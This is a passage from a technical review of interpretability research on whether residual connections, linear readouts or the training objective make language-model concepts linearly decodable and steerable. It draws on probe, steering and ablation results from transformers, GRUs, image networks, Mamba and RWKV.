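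The size of the intervention also matters, because a layer may be nearly linear only on the activations it usually receives. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks one after another raised it by 151, partly because each replacement changed the inputs to the next. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), linear maps replaced five middle MLP layers of GPT-2 Medium without hurting performance, but only with some fine-tuning after each replacement. A strong steering vector also gives later layers unusual inputs, but the model isn't fine-tuned to handle them.

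Hewitt concedes that residual connections very likely make additive functions easier to learn, which would help steering. This is plausible because nearly every block in the untrained OLMo almost copied its input, so training started from a network that carried vectors forward and had to learn any departures from that. But the claim is a hypothesis about training that the algebra can't establish, and none of the comparisons with plain networks by Veit, Nguyen, Li and their colleagues measured steering.

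## Are the linear maps that read activations the real architectural cause?

A running sum can carry any code, so something else has to explain why layers write concepts as fixed vectors. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez and colleagues argue that the cause is the linear maps through which a transformer reads its activations. In their view, the architecture determines what form a network's representations take, and training determines how the network learns them. The argument establishes only that whatever a linear unembedding uses must be linearly decodable from the final activation, not that a concept has the same direction in every context.

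### Two linear interfaces

The first interface is the unembedding, and the second is inside attention. An attention head computes a weight for each token, multiplies each token's activation by a fixed matrix (the value-output map), and adds up the weighted results. The weights depend nonlinearly on the text, but the matrix acts linearly on each activation.

Saurez and colleagues call a concept "communicable" if it meets two conditions. Several contexts must share the same value of the concept, as "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" do. A fixed weighting of the interface's outputs must also recover that value in every context. For the unembedding W, this means that there are weights φ, one per token, such that

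φᵀWh(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

where h(c) is the activation, f(c) is the concept's value and g turns that value into a number. In the model with one coordinate for royalty and one for gender, a weight of 1 on "queen" and −1 on "king" gives twice the gender coordinate.

Their theorem is that every communicable concept occupies a subspace that is the same in all contexts.

### The proof assumes what a probe needs

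The proof first combines the weights and the interface into a vector, w = Wᵀφ, so that the reading is w·h(c). Contexts with the same value have the same reading, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The proof then splits each activation into a part that carries the reading and a part perpendicular to w. The parts that carry the reading span the invariant subspace.

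This split is not unique, as Saurez and colleagues claim it is, because we can add any vector perpendicular to w to the first part and subtract it from the second without changing the reading. The natural way to make it unique is to define the first part as the projection onto w. The theorem then reduces to the claim that a fixed linear probe reads along a fixed line, which is true of every linear probe by definition.

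The earlier example with an XOR coordinate shows that the theorem's conditions are weak. "Queen" was at (1, 1, 2), "king" at (−1, 1, −2), "woman" at (1, −1, −2) and "man" at (−1, −1, 2). The vector w = (1, 0, 0) reads gender correctly from all four, so a network that uses w to read gender meets the conditions, even though the parallelism for gender was −0.6.

Saurez and colleagues also argue that a concept with two values needs only one direction, because two points lie on a line. But each of their points is a representative activation, such as the average for one value. Here the averages are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and neither pair of words differs along the line between those averages.

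The theorem is of some use for steering, because adding a vector v changes the reading by w·v in every context. But many vectors have the same effect on that reading, so a probe alone doesn't determine a steering vector, as Yao and colleagues point out. For example, adding either (2, 0, 0) or (2, 0, 4) changes the reading of "man" to female, but the second moves "man" to (1, −1, 6), which is far from "woman", and would affect any component that reads the third coordinate.

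The theorem assumes an additive residual stream, but its proof never uses that assumption. The proof uses only w·h(c), so it also covers a network without residual connections that ends in a linear unembedding. Residual connections might still matter, because they let more linear maps read each layer's output.

### What would force a constant direction?

Uselis and colleagues prove that activations must have additive, perpendicular components if concepts are read linearly and the reading transfers reliably to new combinations of concepts. They require that a classifier trained on some combinations be correct on all the others, and that its probabilities not depend on which combinations it was trained on. For two binary concepts, the training set can be any three of the four combinations.

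The XOR example fails this requirement. A maximum-margin gender probe fitted on "queen", "king" and "woman" classifies "man" as female. By symmetry, the probe misclassifies whichever word we leave out. In pretrained image models, Uselis and colleagues found that additive structure explained 40–60% of the variance in the probes' directions, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline.

Saurez and colleagues also argue from limited space. A model with 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions can't give every token its own perpendicular direction, so they conclude that the best solution is to build token vectors from a smaller set of shared concept directions. But their proof compares only these two options. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary.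 For example, if the unembedding vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, an activation pointing at one token's vector gives that token the highest score. Matching whole distributions is harder, but limited space doesn't by itself force tokens to share concept directions. Sharing helps because tokens have attributes in common, which is a property of the data.

Attention may provide a better reason. Multiplying an activation by a fixed matrix preserves a nonlinear code as well as a linear one, but averaging several tokens can lose information stored in a nonlinear code. In the ordinary royalty-and-gender code, the average of "queen" and "woman" is (0, 1) and the average of "king" and "man" is (0, −1), so the averages still distinguish gender. In the scrambled code, which stores royalty and royalty times gender, both averages are (0, 0). Later layers can therefore use gender from a head that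 pools tokens only if gender has a constant direction. This pressure would apply to middle layers too, though not to heads that copy mostly from one token. Saurez and colleagues derive how a constant direction passes through attention, but they don't test whether pooling creates one.

### Readers that are only partly linear

Every reader in a transformer begins with a linear map, but what comes next determines which codes it can use.

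| Reader | After the linear map | Can it use gender from the scrambled code? |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | Softmax over scores | No |
| Attention values | Weighted sum over tokens | It can copy the code from one token, but pooling may destroy gender |
| Attention queries and keys | Inner products, then softmax | Yes, because multiplying the two coordinates gives gender |
| MLP layer | ReLU or a similar function | Yes, with two neurons |

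Saurez and colleagues exclude queries and keys from their claim and don't count MLP layers as linear interfaces. Leaving out MLP layers is a large gap, because they do much of a transformer's computation.

Many MLP layers are close to linear on the activations they normally receive. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* reports how much perplexity rises when one MLP layer at a time is replaced with its best linear approximation. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was under 4% for layers 7 to 15 but 513% for the first layer, so some layers do depend on nonlinear decoding. The small increases are weaker evidence for linear reading than they seem, because replacing a layer that contributes little would also raise perplexity only slightly.

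Layer normalisation, which usually comes before each reader, is also nonlinear. It subtracts the activation's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Saurez and colleagues prove that this keeps a concept's direction fixed but makes its size vary with the context. If the gender coordinate is 1 in two activations whose standard deviations are 2 and 10, the readings are 0.5 and 0.1. A cutoff at zero still works, but the exact equality in their definition doesn't carry over from the residual stream to the reader.

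Treating the normalisation as fixed can produce large errors. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) estimated each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's score in GPT-2 Small this way, and the estimates were off by 49% of the average effect. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing the standard deviations with constants, one normalisation step at a time. The error fell to zero, and across four sizes of GPT-2 the loss on filtered text was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. GPT-2 therefore doesn't need this nonlinearity much, although the original model's outputs do depend on it.

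Normalisation could in principle do far more. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network made only of linear maps and normalisation, with three neurons per layer, can fit any labelling of m examples. But the construction needs a number of layers proportional to m, so we can infer little from it about a single normalisation step before a linear map that reads activations.

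### A transformer with a nonlinear head

In their most informative experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with an MLP in place of the linear unembedding. The task was division modulo 97, where results wrap around after 96. For example, 28 divided by 5 is 25, because 5 × 25 = 125, which leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 97. The MLP read the answer from the final activation, and the researchers tested whether a linear probe could read it from the same activation, without letting the probe influence the transformer's training.

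The MLP head reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, and the linear probe reached about 20%. Guessing would score about 1%, so the activation encoded some of the information linearly, but the probe couldn't read most of what the MLP head used. In some other runs, the network arranged its numbers around circles (Fourier structure), and the probe succeeded too. A linear classifier can read a circle because each number's score can peak when the activation points at that number's position.

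This is direct evidence that a network with a nonlinear reader can learn codes that a linear probe can't decode. With a linear unembedding, this gap would be impossible, because a head with 95% accuracy would itself be a linear probe with 95% accuracy. Saurez and colleagues describe changing only the head, so the transformer presumably kept its residual connections. If so, those connections were not enough to make the answer linearly decodable. Gradient descent on a classification task wasn't enough either, which counts against the broad claim that the objective produces linear structure in any architecture.

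However, the experiment has an important confound. An MLP head is one more hidden layer followed by a linear map, so the answer still becomes linearly decodable inside the head. Such heads usually have no residual connection around them, so replacing the unembedding probably also removed the direct additive path from the activation to the output scores. Repeating the experiment with a residual connection around the MLP would show which change mattered.

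It is also a small test on an artificial task. Saurez and colleagues don't report how many runs developed circles, or how often circles appear in matched runs with a linear unembedding. As a rough comparison, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that one-layer transformers with a linear unembedding learned multiplication modulo 113 using Fourier structure in about 80% of runs. Results can therefore vary between runs with linear heads too.

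Nguyen also shows that a search for circles can miss them if the numbers are in the wrong order. In numerical order, the embeddings of one of these transformers seemed to use all frequencies equally, but sorting the numbers by discrete logarithm revealed just four strong frequencies. A number's discrete logarithm is the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number, so it turns division into subtraction. For example, modulo 97, the first three powers of 5 are 5, 25 and 28, so dividing 28 by 5 means subtracting 1 from 3. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes the same conversion for division.

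Saurez and colleagues don't say which order they used. The wrong order could hide Fourier structure, but this is less likely because they found it in some runs. The gap between the probe and the MLP head doesn't depend on the order. Neither result measures parallelism, so the experiment supports the linear-reader account of decoding but doesn't test whether directions are constant.

### Does the word "France" point to France?

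Saurez and colleagues also derive a "self-reference property" from their theorem by also assuming that each concept has a single direction. It predicts that the activation for the word "France" points along the same direction as the France component of "the country of the Eiffel Tower". To test this in LLaMA3-8B, they compared the activation for each class word with the average activation for descriptions that didn't name the class.

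The class word was closer to its own descriptions than to those of other classes in 91.5% of attention heads for countries, 97.6% for animals, 86.0% for cartoon characters and 89.6% for emotions. (These numbers come from the paper's figure; its text gives a slightly higher range.) This is good evidence that words and descriptions share structure. But the property implies nearly parallel vectors, and the test requires only that one cosine similarity exceed another.

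They then used the class words as classifiers, without training on any descriptions. The best head in LLaMA3-8B scored 84% on six classes of animal and 52% on six emotions. Reporting only the best of many heads inflates these scores somewhat. GPT-2 Small, which has the same linear interfaces, scored 25% and 17% on the same tasks, where chance is 17%. Its text output identified the emotion 50% of the time, so a failure to learn the distinction can't fully explain its low score on emotions. Linear interfaces alone evidently don't guarantee that class words supply usable directions.

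*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found ten cases where a steering vector worked although the unembedding couldn't read the relevant information from the activations. A small nonlinear probe could read it in five of them. Later layers can evidently use information outside the directions the unembedding reads, which complicates the account of readers other than the unembedding.

### One linear map, two explanations

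The theorems by Jiang and colleagues depend on the linear unembedding, which is part of the architecture. They cover many possible networks below the unembedding, but don't cover other kinds of readout.

The gradient shows how closely the two causes are connected. For one training example, gradient descent on cross-entropy pushes the final activation in the direction

w(y) − Σ p(t)w(t),

where w(y) is the unembedding vector of the true next token and the sum averages all the unembedding vectors using the model's probabilities p(t). In the "Long live the" example, the model gave "king" 72% and "queen" 26%. If the true word is "queen", this push is (0.04, 1.46), almost exactly along the gender coordinate. The data and the loss determine the size of each error, and the linear map turns those errors into a direction. With an MLP head, the effect of changing the activation depends on the activation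 itself, so the same errors could push in different directions in different contexts.

It therefore makes little sense to ask how much of the final layer's linearity comes from the objective and how much from the readout. Saurez and colleagues call the two explanations complementary, which fits the evidence better than their claim that the architecture makes linearity necessary.

New architectures mostly keep this shared cause. Godey and Artzi note that recent alternatives to the transformer change the hidden layers but still end in a single linear map followed by softmax. They also report a problem with that map. In several families of language models, 95–99% of the size of the gradient at the token scores was lost in backpropagation through the unembedding, because the hidden activation has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. Researchers have already proposed nonlinear output layers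 for a related problem, but Godey and Artzi show that nonlinearity alone doesn't remove this bottleneck. With a nonlinear output layer, a linear probe for the next token could fail on the activation that feeds that layer, even if every hidden layer kept its residual connections.

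## What is found in networks without residual connections?

Networks without residual connections are the most direct test of the residual account. So far, the results count against the idea that these connections make concepts linearly decodable. Image networks with weaker residual connections, or none, still develop linearly decodable classes, sometimes more clearly than standard networks do. Conversely, some small recurrent networks that build up their state by addition store information that a linear probe can't decode. Few of these experiments measured parallelism or steering, so it is much less clear whether residual connections help keep directions constant.

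### Additions across layers and across time

Residual connections add information across a network's layers, but recurrent networks can also add it across time. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the new state is

hₜ = (1 − z)hₜ₋₁ + zu,

where u is a newly computed vector and z is a gate between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. If z is 0.1, the network keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new one. LSTMs have a similar path, but plain recurrent networks don't. A network may therefore lack residual connections and still have additive updates.

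| Network | Additions across layers | Additions across time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional classifier | No | – |
| Masked autoencoder with weakened shortcuts | Yes, but weaker | – |
| Diffusion model with a residual-free encoder | Only at the encoder's output, and in the decoder | – |
| Residual-free transformer | No | – |
| GRU with one layer | – | Yes |
| Stacked LSTM or GRU with residual connections | Yes | Yes |

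### Early probes of image classifiers

Some of the oldest evidence comes from Alain and Bengio (2016). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of each layer. One of the networks recognised handwritten digits using two convolutional and two fully connected layers, without residual connections or other additive updates. After training, the probes' error fell at every step through the network, with one minor exception.

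Classes also became easier to decode with depth in two much larger classifiers. The improvement was steady in Inception v3, which has no residual connections and concatenates the outputs of parallel branches instead of adding them. In ResNet-50, which has residual connections, probe error fell from 94% after the first block probed to 31% after the last. The two networks' error rates aren't comparable because the probes used different reductions of the activations, but the Inception v3 result shows that the trend doesn't require residual connections.

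The digit network also shows why decoding is weak evidence for any of the three accounts. Before training, its random layers had already reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%. Random nonlinear features can make classes easier to separate with a linear map without any training. Training improved the probes further, but a researcher who looked only at the trained network could overestimate training's effect.

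Alain and Bengio also built a deliberately bad network, with 128 fully connected layers and one long connection that bypassed the first half. The connection made the network trainable, but when they probed the bypassed layers, they found no useful signal. A network with such a connection can therefore solve its task while many of its layers learn nothing.

### Weaker shortcuts can improve probes

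Weakening the residual connections in masked autoencoders made image classes easier to decode linearly. These networks learn from unlabelled pictures, using an encoder to process the visible parts of each picture and a decoder to reconstruct the hidden parts. In *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) replaced x + F(x) in the encoder with αx + F(x), where α falls steadily with depth.

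In the main experiment, α fell to 0.6 in the last of 12 blocks. Each block has two residual connections, so the original input reaches the end of the encoder with only about 0.2% of its weight. But the last block still passes on a sizeable share of its own input, so the experiment weakens residual connections without removing them.

On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, linear-probe accuracy rose from 67.8% to 72.7%. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture from the training pictures with the most similar activations, rose much more, from 27.4% to 63.9%. This difference suggests that much of the class information was already linearly decodable in the standard encoder, but that other details of the picture dominated the distances between activations. Unlike a nearest-neighbour classifier, a linear probe can give those details no weight.

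The comparison is confounded because Zhang and colleagues also added connections from encoder layers to decoder layers, which the original autoencoder lacks. In their tests on ImageNet-100, a smaller dataset with 100 classes, the standard encoder scored 76.5% with a linear probe. Weakening its residual connections raised the score to 83.6% with the added encoder-to-decoder connections, but lowered it to 61.5% without them.

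The likely reason is that the decoder needs fine detail to reconstruct a picture. If that detail can't reach the decoder by another route, the final encoder layer has to store it along with the more abstract information that identifies the class. So the effect of a residual connection on probing depends on what that layer has to retain for the training objective.

U-ViT, an image-generating network that already has long connections between its two halves, provides a cleaner comparison. Weakening its residual connections to 0.7 raised linear-probe accuracy from 62.5% to 66.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.8% to 76.1% on ImageNet-100. Both versions had the long connections, so those can't explain the gain.

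These experiments are evidence against a simple version of the residual account, in which stronger additive connections make concepts more linearly decodable. But they don't measure parallelism, and a probe's score could rise just because the activations contain more class information or less irrelevant detail.

### Transformers that lose the shortcut entirely

Removing residual connections from a transformer without changing anything else can destroy information before a probe can read it. Attention averages over tokens, so repeated attention makes them more alike. Suppose each of two tokens attends to itself with weight 0.75 and to the other with weight 0.25. Each attention layer halves the difference between their activations, so twelve layers reduce it to about 0.02% of its original size. With a residual connection around each layer, the difference shrinks by only a quarter per layer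 relative to what the tokens share, which leaves about 3% after twelve layers.

This problem is called rank collapse. Once all the tokens have nearly the same activation, neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe can recover the information that distinguishes them. A fair test of whether residual connections cause networks to encode concepts as directions therefore requires a transformer that has learned its task without them.

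He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, prevented the collapse by changing how attention is initialized and rescaling it according to token position. Their best residual-free language models matched the training loss of standard transformers after about five times as many training steps. They acknowledge that one of their alternative methods isn't strictly free of shortcuts because, unlike their main method, it adds a copy of each token's value vector inside attention.

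Attention seems to need residual connections more than any other component does. *Always Skip Attention* (Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) argues that self-attention is inherently ill-conditioned, meaning that it responds far more strongly to some changes in its input than to others, which makes training difficult. The paper also notes that earlier convolutional networks performed well without residual connections. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) replaces softmax attention with a form designed to train stably without them.

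A careful choice of initial weights can also solve much of the problem. In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025) used this method to train image transformers with no residual connections. On dense prediction, where a network labels parts of a picture instead of the whole, these transformers outperformed strong baselines that had residual connections. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn useful representations without residual connections, but a benchmark score doesn't measure the geometry of those representations.

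More direct evidence comes from an image generator in which an encoder summarises a noisy picture and a decoder removes the noise. Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, removed the residual connections around every attention and MLP layer in the encoder. They trained linear probes to identify ImageNet classes from each encoder's activations, and the probes were more accurate on the residual-free encoder at both model sizes tested. The residual-free encoder also did better with a nearest-neighbour classifier, even though it had only 12 blocks and the standard encoder had 20.

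The standard encoder lost 7.8 percentage points of linear-probe accuracy between its best block and its output in the smaller model, and 4.7 in the larger one. The residual-free encoder lost only 1.2 and 1.1 points. The residual-free encoder's output is the sum of its input and all its block outputs, which gives the decoder access to fine detail. The encoder therefore still has an additive path, but the outputs are added only after the last block, so no block receives a running sum as its input.

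This is the strongest evidence here that a transformer's hidden layers can become linearly decodable without residual connections. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Ji and colleagues also changed the initial weights and how the encoder passes information to the decoder. These changes could explain why the residual-free encoder did better, but its classes were still linearly decodable.

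### A memory made of magnitudes

The opposite result appears in small GRUs, which have additive updates but can learn a code that linear probes fail to read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 30. The network reads the whole sequence, receives a start signal, and then must output the tokens in order, so its state at the end of the input must store both the tokens and their order.

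They expected each position to have its own subspace, with one part of the state holding the first token, another the second, and so on. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the dimensions for some positions with values from a different sequence. If each position has its own subspace, the network should output the new tokens at those positions and leave the rest unchanged.

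Swapping the subspaces for individual tokens worked in large GRUs and failed completely in small ones, although even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences correctly. Some medium-sized GRUs stored pairs of neighbouring tokens instead, so a second test swapped the subspaces that encode pairs. This also failed in the smallest GRUs.

Csordás and colleagues then noticed that the gates in a small GRU closed gradually as it read the sequence, which gave each new token a smaller weight than the last. They call the result an onion representation. Every position uses the same set of token directions, and the size of a token's vector indicates its position. The network outputs the token with the largest vector, receives that token back as its next input, and subtracts its vector from the state, which leaves the next token's vector as the largest.

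For example, in one dimension, token A could be +1 and token B −1, with weights of 1 for the first position and 0.4 for the second.

| Sequence | State | First token, from the sign | State after removing it | Second token, from the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A | 1.4 | A | 0.4 | A |
| A B | 0.6 | A | −0.4 | B |
| B A | −0.6 | B | 0.4 | A |
| B B | −1.4 | B | −0.4 | B |

The first token is linearly decodable, but the second is not, because no single cutoff separates the values for A (1.4 and −0.6) from those for B (0.6 and −1.4). Changing the second token from B to A still adds 0.8 whatever the first token is, so the second token's parallelism is 1. The onion code is therefore a counterexample to the claims that concepts are linearly decodable and occupy separate subspaces, but not to the claims that they have constant directions or that activations are sums of vectors.

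The intervention that worked on the small networks supports this reading. To replace one token with another, Csordás and colleagues added the difference between the two tokens' learned vectors, scaled according to position. For a given replacement at a given position, this vector is the same in every sequence, much like a steering vector. But choosing it requires knowing which token is already there, and a linear probe can't identify that token.

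The table compares the interventions with linear probes trained to read the whole sequence from the final state. The last column shows results for GRUs trained without feedback, which received a blank token instead of their own previous output while repeating the sequence.

| State size | Swap single-token subspaces | Swap token-pair subspaces | Add scaled token difference | Linear probe | Linear probe, trained without feedback |
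|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% | 1% | 31% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% | 1% | 89% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% | 31% | 98% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% | 89% | 100% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% |

The scaled difference also worked in large networks, so its success alone doesn't identify an onion code. Large GRUs close different groups of gates sharply at different positions, which freezes a separate part of the state for each token, and the learned scaling can imitate this pattern. The evidence for the onion code in small GRUs is that the scaled difference worked while subspace swaps and linear probes failed. A nonlinear MLP probe also decoded only 4% of sequences at size 64, while a probe that removed one token at a time decoded 97%.

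### Why did the code change?

All of these GRUs had the same kind of additive update and learned the same task, so additive updates are not enough to make stored information linearly decodable. The encoding changes with size partly because smaller networks have room for fewer directions. A code that a linear probe can read needs a separate direction for each of the 270 combinations of 30 tokens and nine positions. The onion code needs only 30 directions, because each position reuses them at a different scale.

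However, lack of space doesn't fully explain the result. At size 64, GRUs trained without feedback solved the task and stored the sequence in a form that a linear probe could read 89% of the time. With feedback, GRUs of the same size used the onion code instead. Feedback lets the network remove each token after producing it, so the later tokens don't have to be readable yet.

This fits a narrow version of the linear-reader account. The GRU's output layer is linear and needs to read only the next token at each step. That token is linearly decodable at that step, while the others can remain obscured by larger vectors. A linear reader therefore doesn't force a network to make everything in its memory linearly decodable at once.

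The experiment can't show what would happen without additive updates, because every GRU has them. The onion code may depend on them, since the network builds its state by adding scaled vectors and reads it by subtracting them. The plain recurrent networks that Vafidis and colleagues trained on several questions at once had no additive updates and still learned linearly decodable variables. Together, these results suggest that additive updates across time are neither necessary nor sufficient for linear decoding.

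Rounding errors also limit how many tokens an onion code can store. With a weight ratio of 0.4, the ninth token enters at only 0.07% of the first token's size, so later tokens would eventually be lost. The code suits a sequence that the network needs in a fixed order, but not a memory from which it might need any item at any time. Language models often need that kind of memory, so the result shows that networks can learn such codes but isn't good evidence that large language models store most concepts this way.

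### Recurrent networks that aren't residual-free

More recently, *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared four-layer transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and Mamba models trained on small tasks. Mamba is a sequence model that updates a running state instead of using attention. All of the networks had residual connections, including the LSTMs and GRUs, which had them between blocks according to the paper's appendix. Comparing the recurrent networks with the transformers therefore can't test the residual account, but the study can show how much linear decoding varies among networks that all have residual connections.

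In one task, parity, the network has to report whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. In another, it has to count the brackets that are currently open. The scores below range from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect decoding).

| Task | Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
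| Parity | LSTM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Parity | GRU | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Open brackets | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open brackets | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open brackets | LSTM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open brackets | GRU | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The transformer made the bracket count readable in its first layer but needed all four layers for parity. The number of open brackets is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a linear map can read it from any activation that tracks those two totals, but it can't read parity from totals in the same way. The GRU's high early average for parity comes mostly from one training run that solved the task in the first layer.

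Jiang also changed what the networks had to predict while keeping the inputs and architecture the same. One group predicted the type of the innermost open bracket, and another predicted only how many brackets were open. In the transformer's third layer, a linear probe identified the bracket type with 96% accuracy in the first group and 54% in the second (chance was 50%). This supports the objective account, because the residual connections were the same in both groups. However, in larger pretrained models the difference disappeared when Jiang compared checkpoints with equal task accuracy.

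### Deleting a probe's direction may delete nothing

A common way to test whether a network uses a concept is to find a probe direction, remove it from the activations and see whether performance falls. Jiang found that the concept often remains decodable after removing the direction. A new probe using the remaining directions recovered almost all of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 training runs across the small models and tasks.

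Suppose a network stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. If the rest of the network uses the first coordinate, its performance falls even though y is still stored. If it uses the second, its performance stays the same even though it depends on y.

The concept y still has a single direction, (1, 1), because changing y moves the activation along it. Removing that direction would leave (0, 0), from which y can't be read. The mistake is to treat the probe's weights, (1, 0), as the direction along which y varies.

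Jiang then removed more of the information by repeatedly fitting a probe and deleting its direction, until new probes did no better than chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. On parity and a task about reordering three items, this removed 78–98% of the network's above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most about 4%. The networks therefore did depend on this information, although the first test had suggested otherwise.

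The exception was Mamba on parity, where the average loss was 46% and varied widely between runs. In one run, Mamba still solved the task after linear probes could no longer detect parity, so the remaining activation presumably encoded it nonlinearly. In the bracket task, deleting random directions also did much damage once they covered most of the state. When only 32 directions were removed, the transformer lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% for random directions. The difference was less clear for the LSTM, which lost 57%, compared with 28% for random directions.

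If deleting one probe direction did less damage in a network without residual connections, the network might simply store the concept in more than one place. A fair comparison would refit the probe after each deletion and delete random directions as a control.

### A matched pair of language models

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, trained two language models, one with residual connections and one without, that come close to what a direct test needs. Both have 24 layers and were trained to predict the next token on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text. With the same optimiser, the standard model averaged 45.2% on eight benchmarks and the residual-free model averaged 43.5%, so removing the connections reduced accuracy only slightly. However, both models were weak. They scored about 51% on Winogrande, where each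 question has two possible answers and guessing would score about 50%.

The work was mainly about quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and communication. With activations stored in 6 bits and weights in 8, the standard model's average fell to 34.8% and the residual-free model's to 41.4%. The standard model has a few coordinates with extreme values, which make the others hard to round accurately. Its residual connections pass each coordinate on, including any extreme value. In the residual-free model, each layer mixes many coordinates, so its values stay close to a normal distribution.

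This difference doesn't show whether either model encodes concepts as directions, because rotating all the activations could spread extreme values over many coordinates without changing the angle between any two concept steps. But one very large coordinate can dominate a cosine similarity and make two otherwise different steps look parallel, so a comparison should measure parallelism both before and after rescaling the coordinates.

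The most useful experiment would be to probe and steer for the same concepts in two models, one with residual connections and one without. Both would need the same data, optimiser and initial weights, as far as stable training allows. Ji and colleagues gave their residual-free model orthogonal initial weights and a special scaling of attention, so a standard model with the same changes would be a useful control. Researchers could then compare checkpoints with equal prediction loss, using only concepts that both models handle equally well, and repeat the comparison over several training runs.

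For each concept and layer, researchers could fit a probe in one set of contexts, test it in another, and measure how parallel the concept's steps are. For steering, they could estimate a separate vector at each layer, scale it to the typical size of that layer's activations, and measure its effect on the target concept and on unrelated ones. Reusing one vector at every layer would be unfair to the residual-free model, whose layers don't share coordinates. Testing models with weakened residual connections would show whether any effect grows steadily with the strength of those connections.

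Lower parallelism in the residual-free model's middle layers would support the residual account, provided that the concepts were as easy to decode as in the model with residual connections and that both models predicted text equally well. If parallelism stayed the same but steering became weaker, residual connections would matter mainly because they carry an added vector forward. If neither changed, it would be hard to argue that residual connections are why these concepts have usable directions.

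## Do probes and steering carry over to Mamba, RWKV and transformers with several residual streams?

Standard tools for reading and steering concepts mostly work on Mamba and RWKV, two families of language models that replace attention with a recurrent state. This shows that linear encoding doesn't need attention. Whether it needs residual connections is still open, because both families keep them between layers. The recurrent state is better for testing this, because it carries information from token to token outside the residual stream.

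### How a state replaces attention

An attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token and compares each new token's query with all the keys. A recurrent layer instead keeps one state of fixed size. In the simplest version, which *PACE* (2026) describes, the state is a matrix S. For each token t, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, and then

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ and oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ,

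where o is what the layer reads from the state. Suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value (3, 1), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (0, 2). The state then has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). A query of (1, 0) returns the first token's value, and a query of (0, 1) returns the second's.

RWKV-6 belongs to the same family. As *DeltaLog* (2026) explains, it shrinks the old state before adding the new term, so old information fades. Mamba's update is

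sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜsₜ + Dₜxₜ,

where the matrices can depend on the current token.

These equations describe how a single layer processes the text in sequence. Between layers, Mamba adds each layer's output to its input, as a transformer does. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) writes this as xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Mamba(xₗ), where l is the layer number. RWKV also has residual blocks.

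The recurrent state is therefore the closest thing in these models to a place outside the residual stream, but it still has the features being tested. Each token adds to the state, later tokens read it through linear maps, and everything in it comes from the residual stream and returns there.

### Tools that work on the residual stream

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) compared steering in Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same data. They fine-tuned both models to chat and tried to change seven behaviours, such as making up facts. For each behaviour, the steering vector was the average activation for answers that showed it minus the average for answers that didn't. Steering changed a behaviour's probability by at most about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and barely affected sycophancy in either. In a larger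 pair of models, steering changed some behaviours less in RWKV-v5 7B than in Llama 2, but its effects were more consistent across layers in RWKV.

The second tool was the tuned lens, which fits a linear map at each layer to predict the next token from that layer's activations. Its predictions improved steadily with depth in Mamba and RWKV, as they do in transformers.

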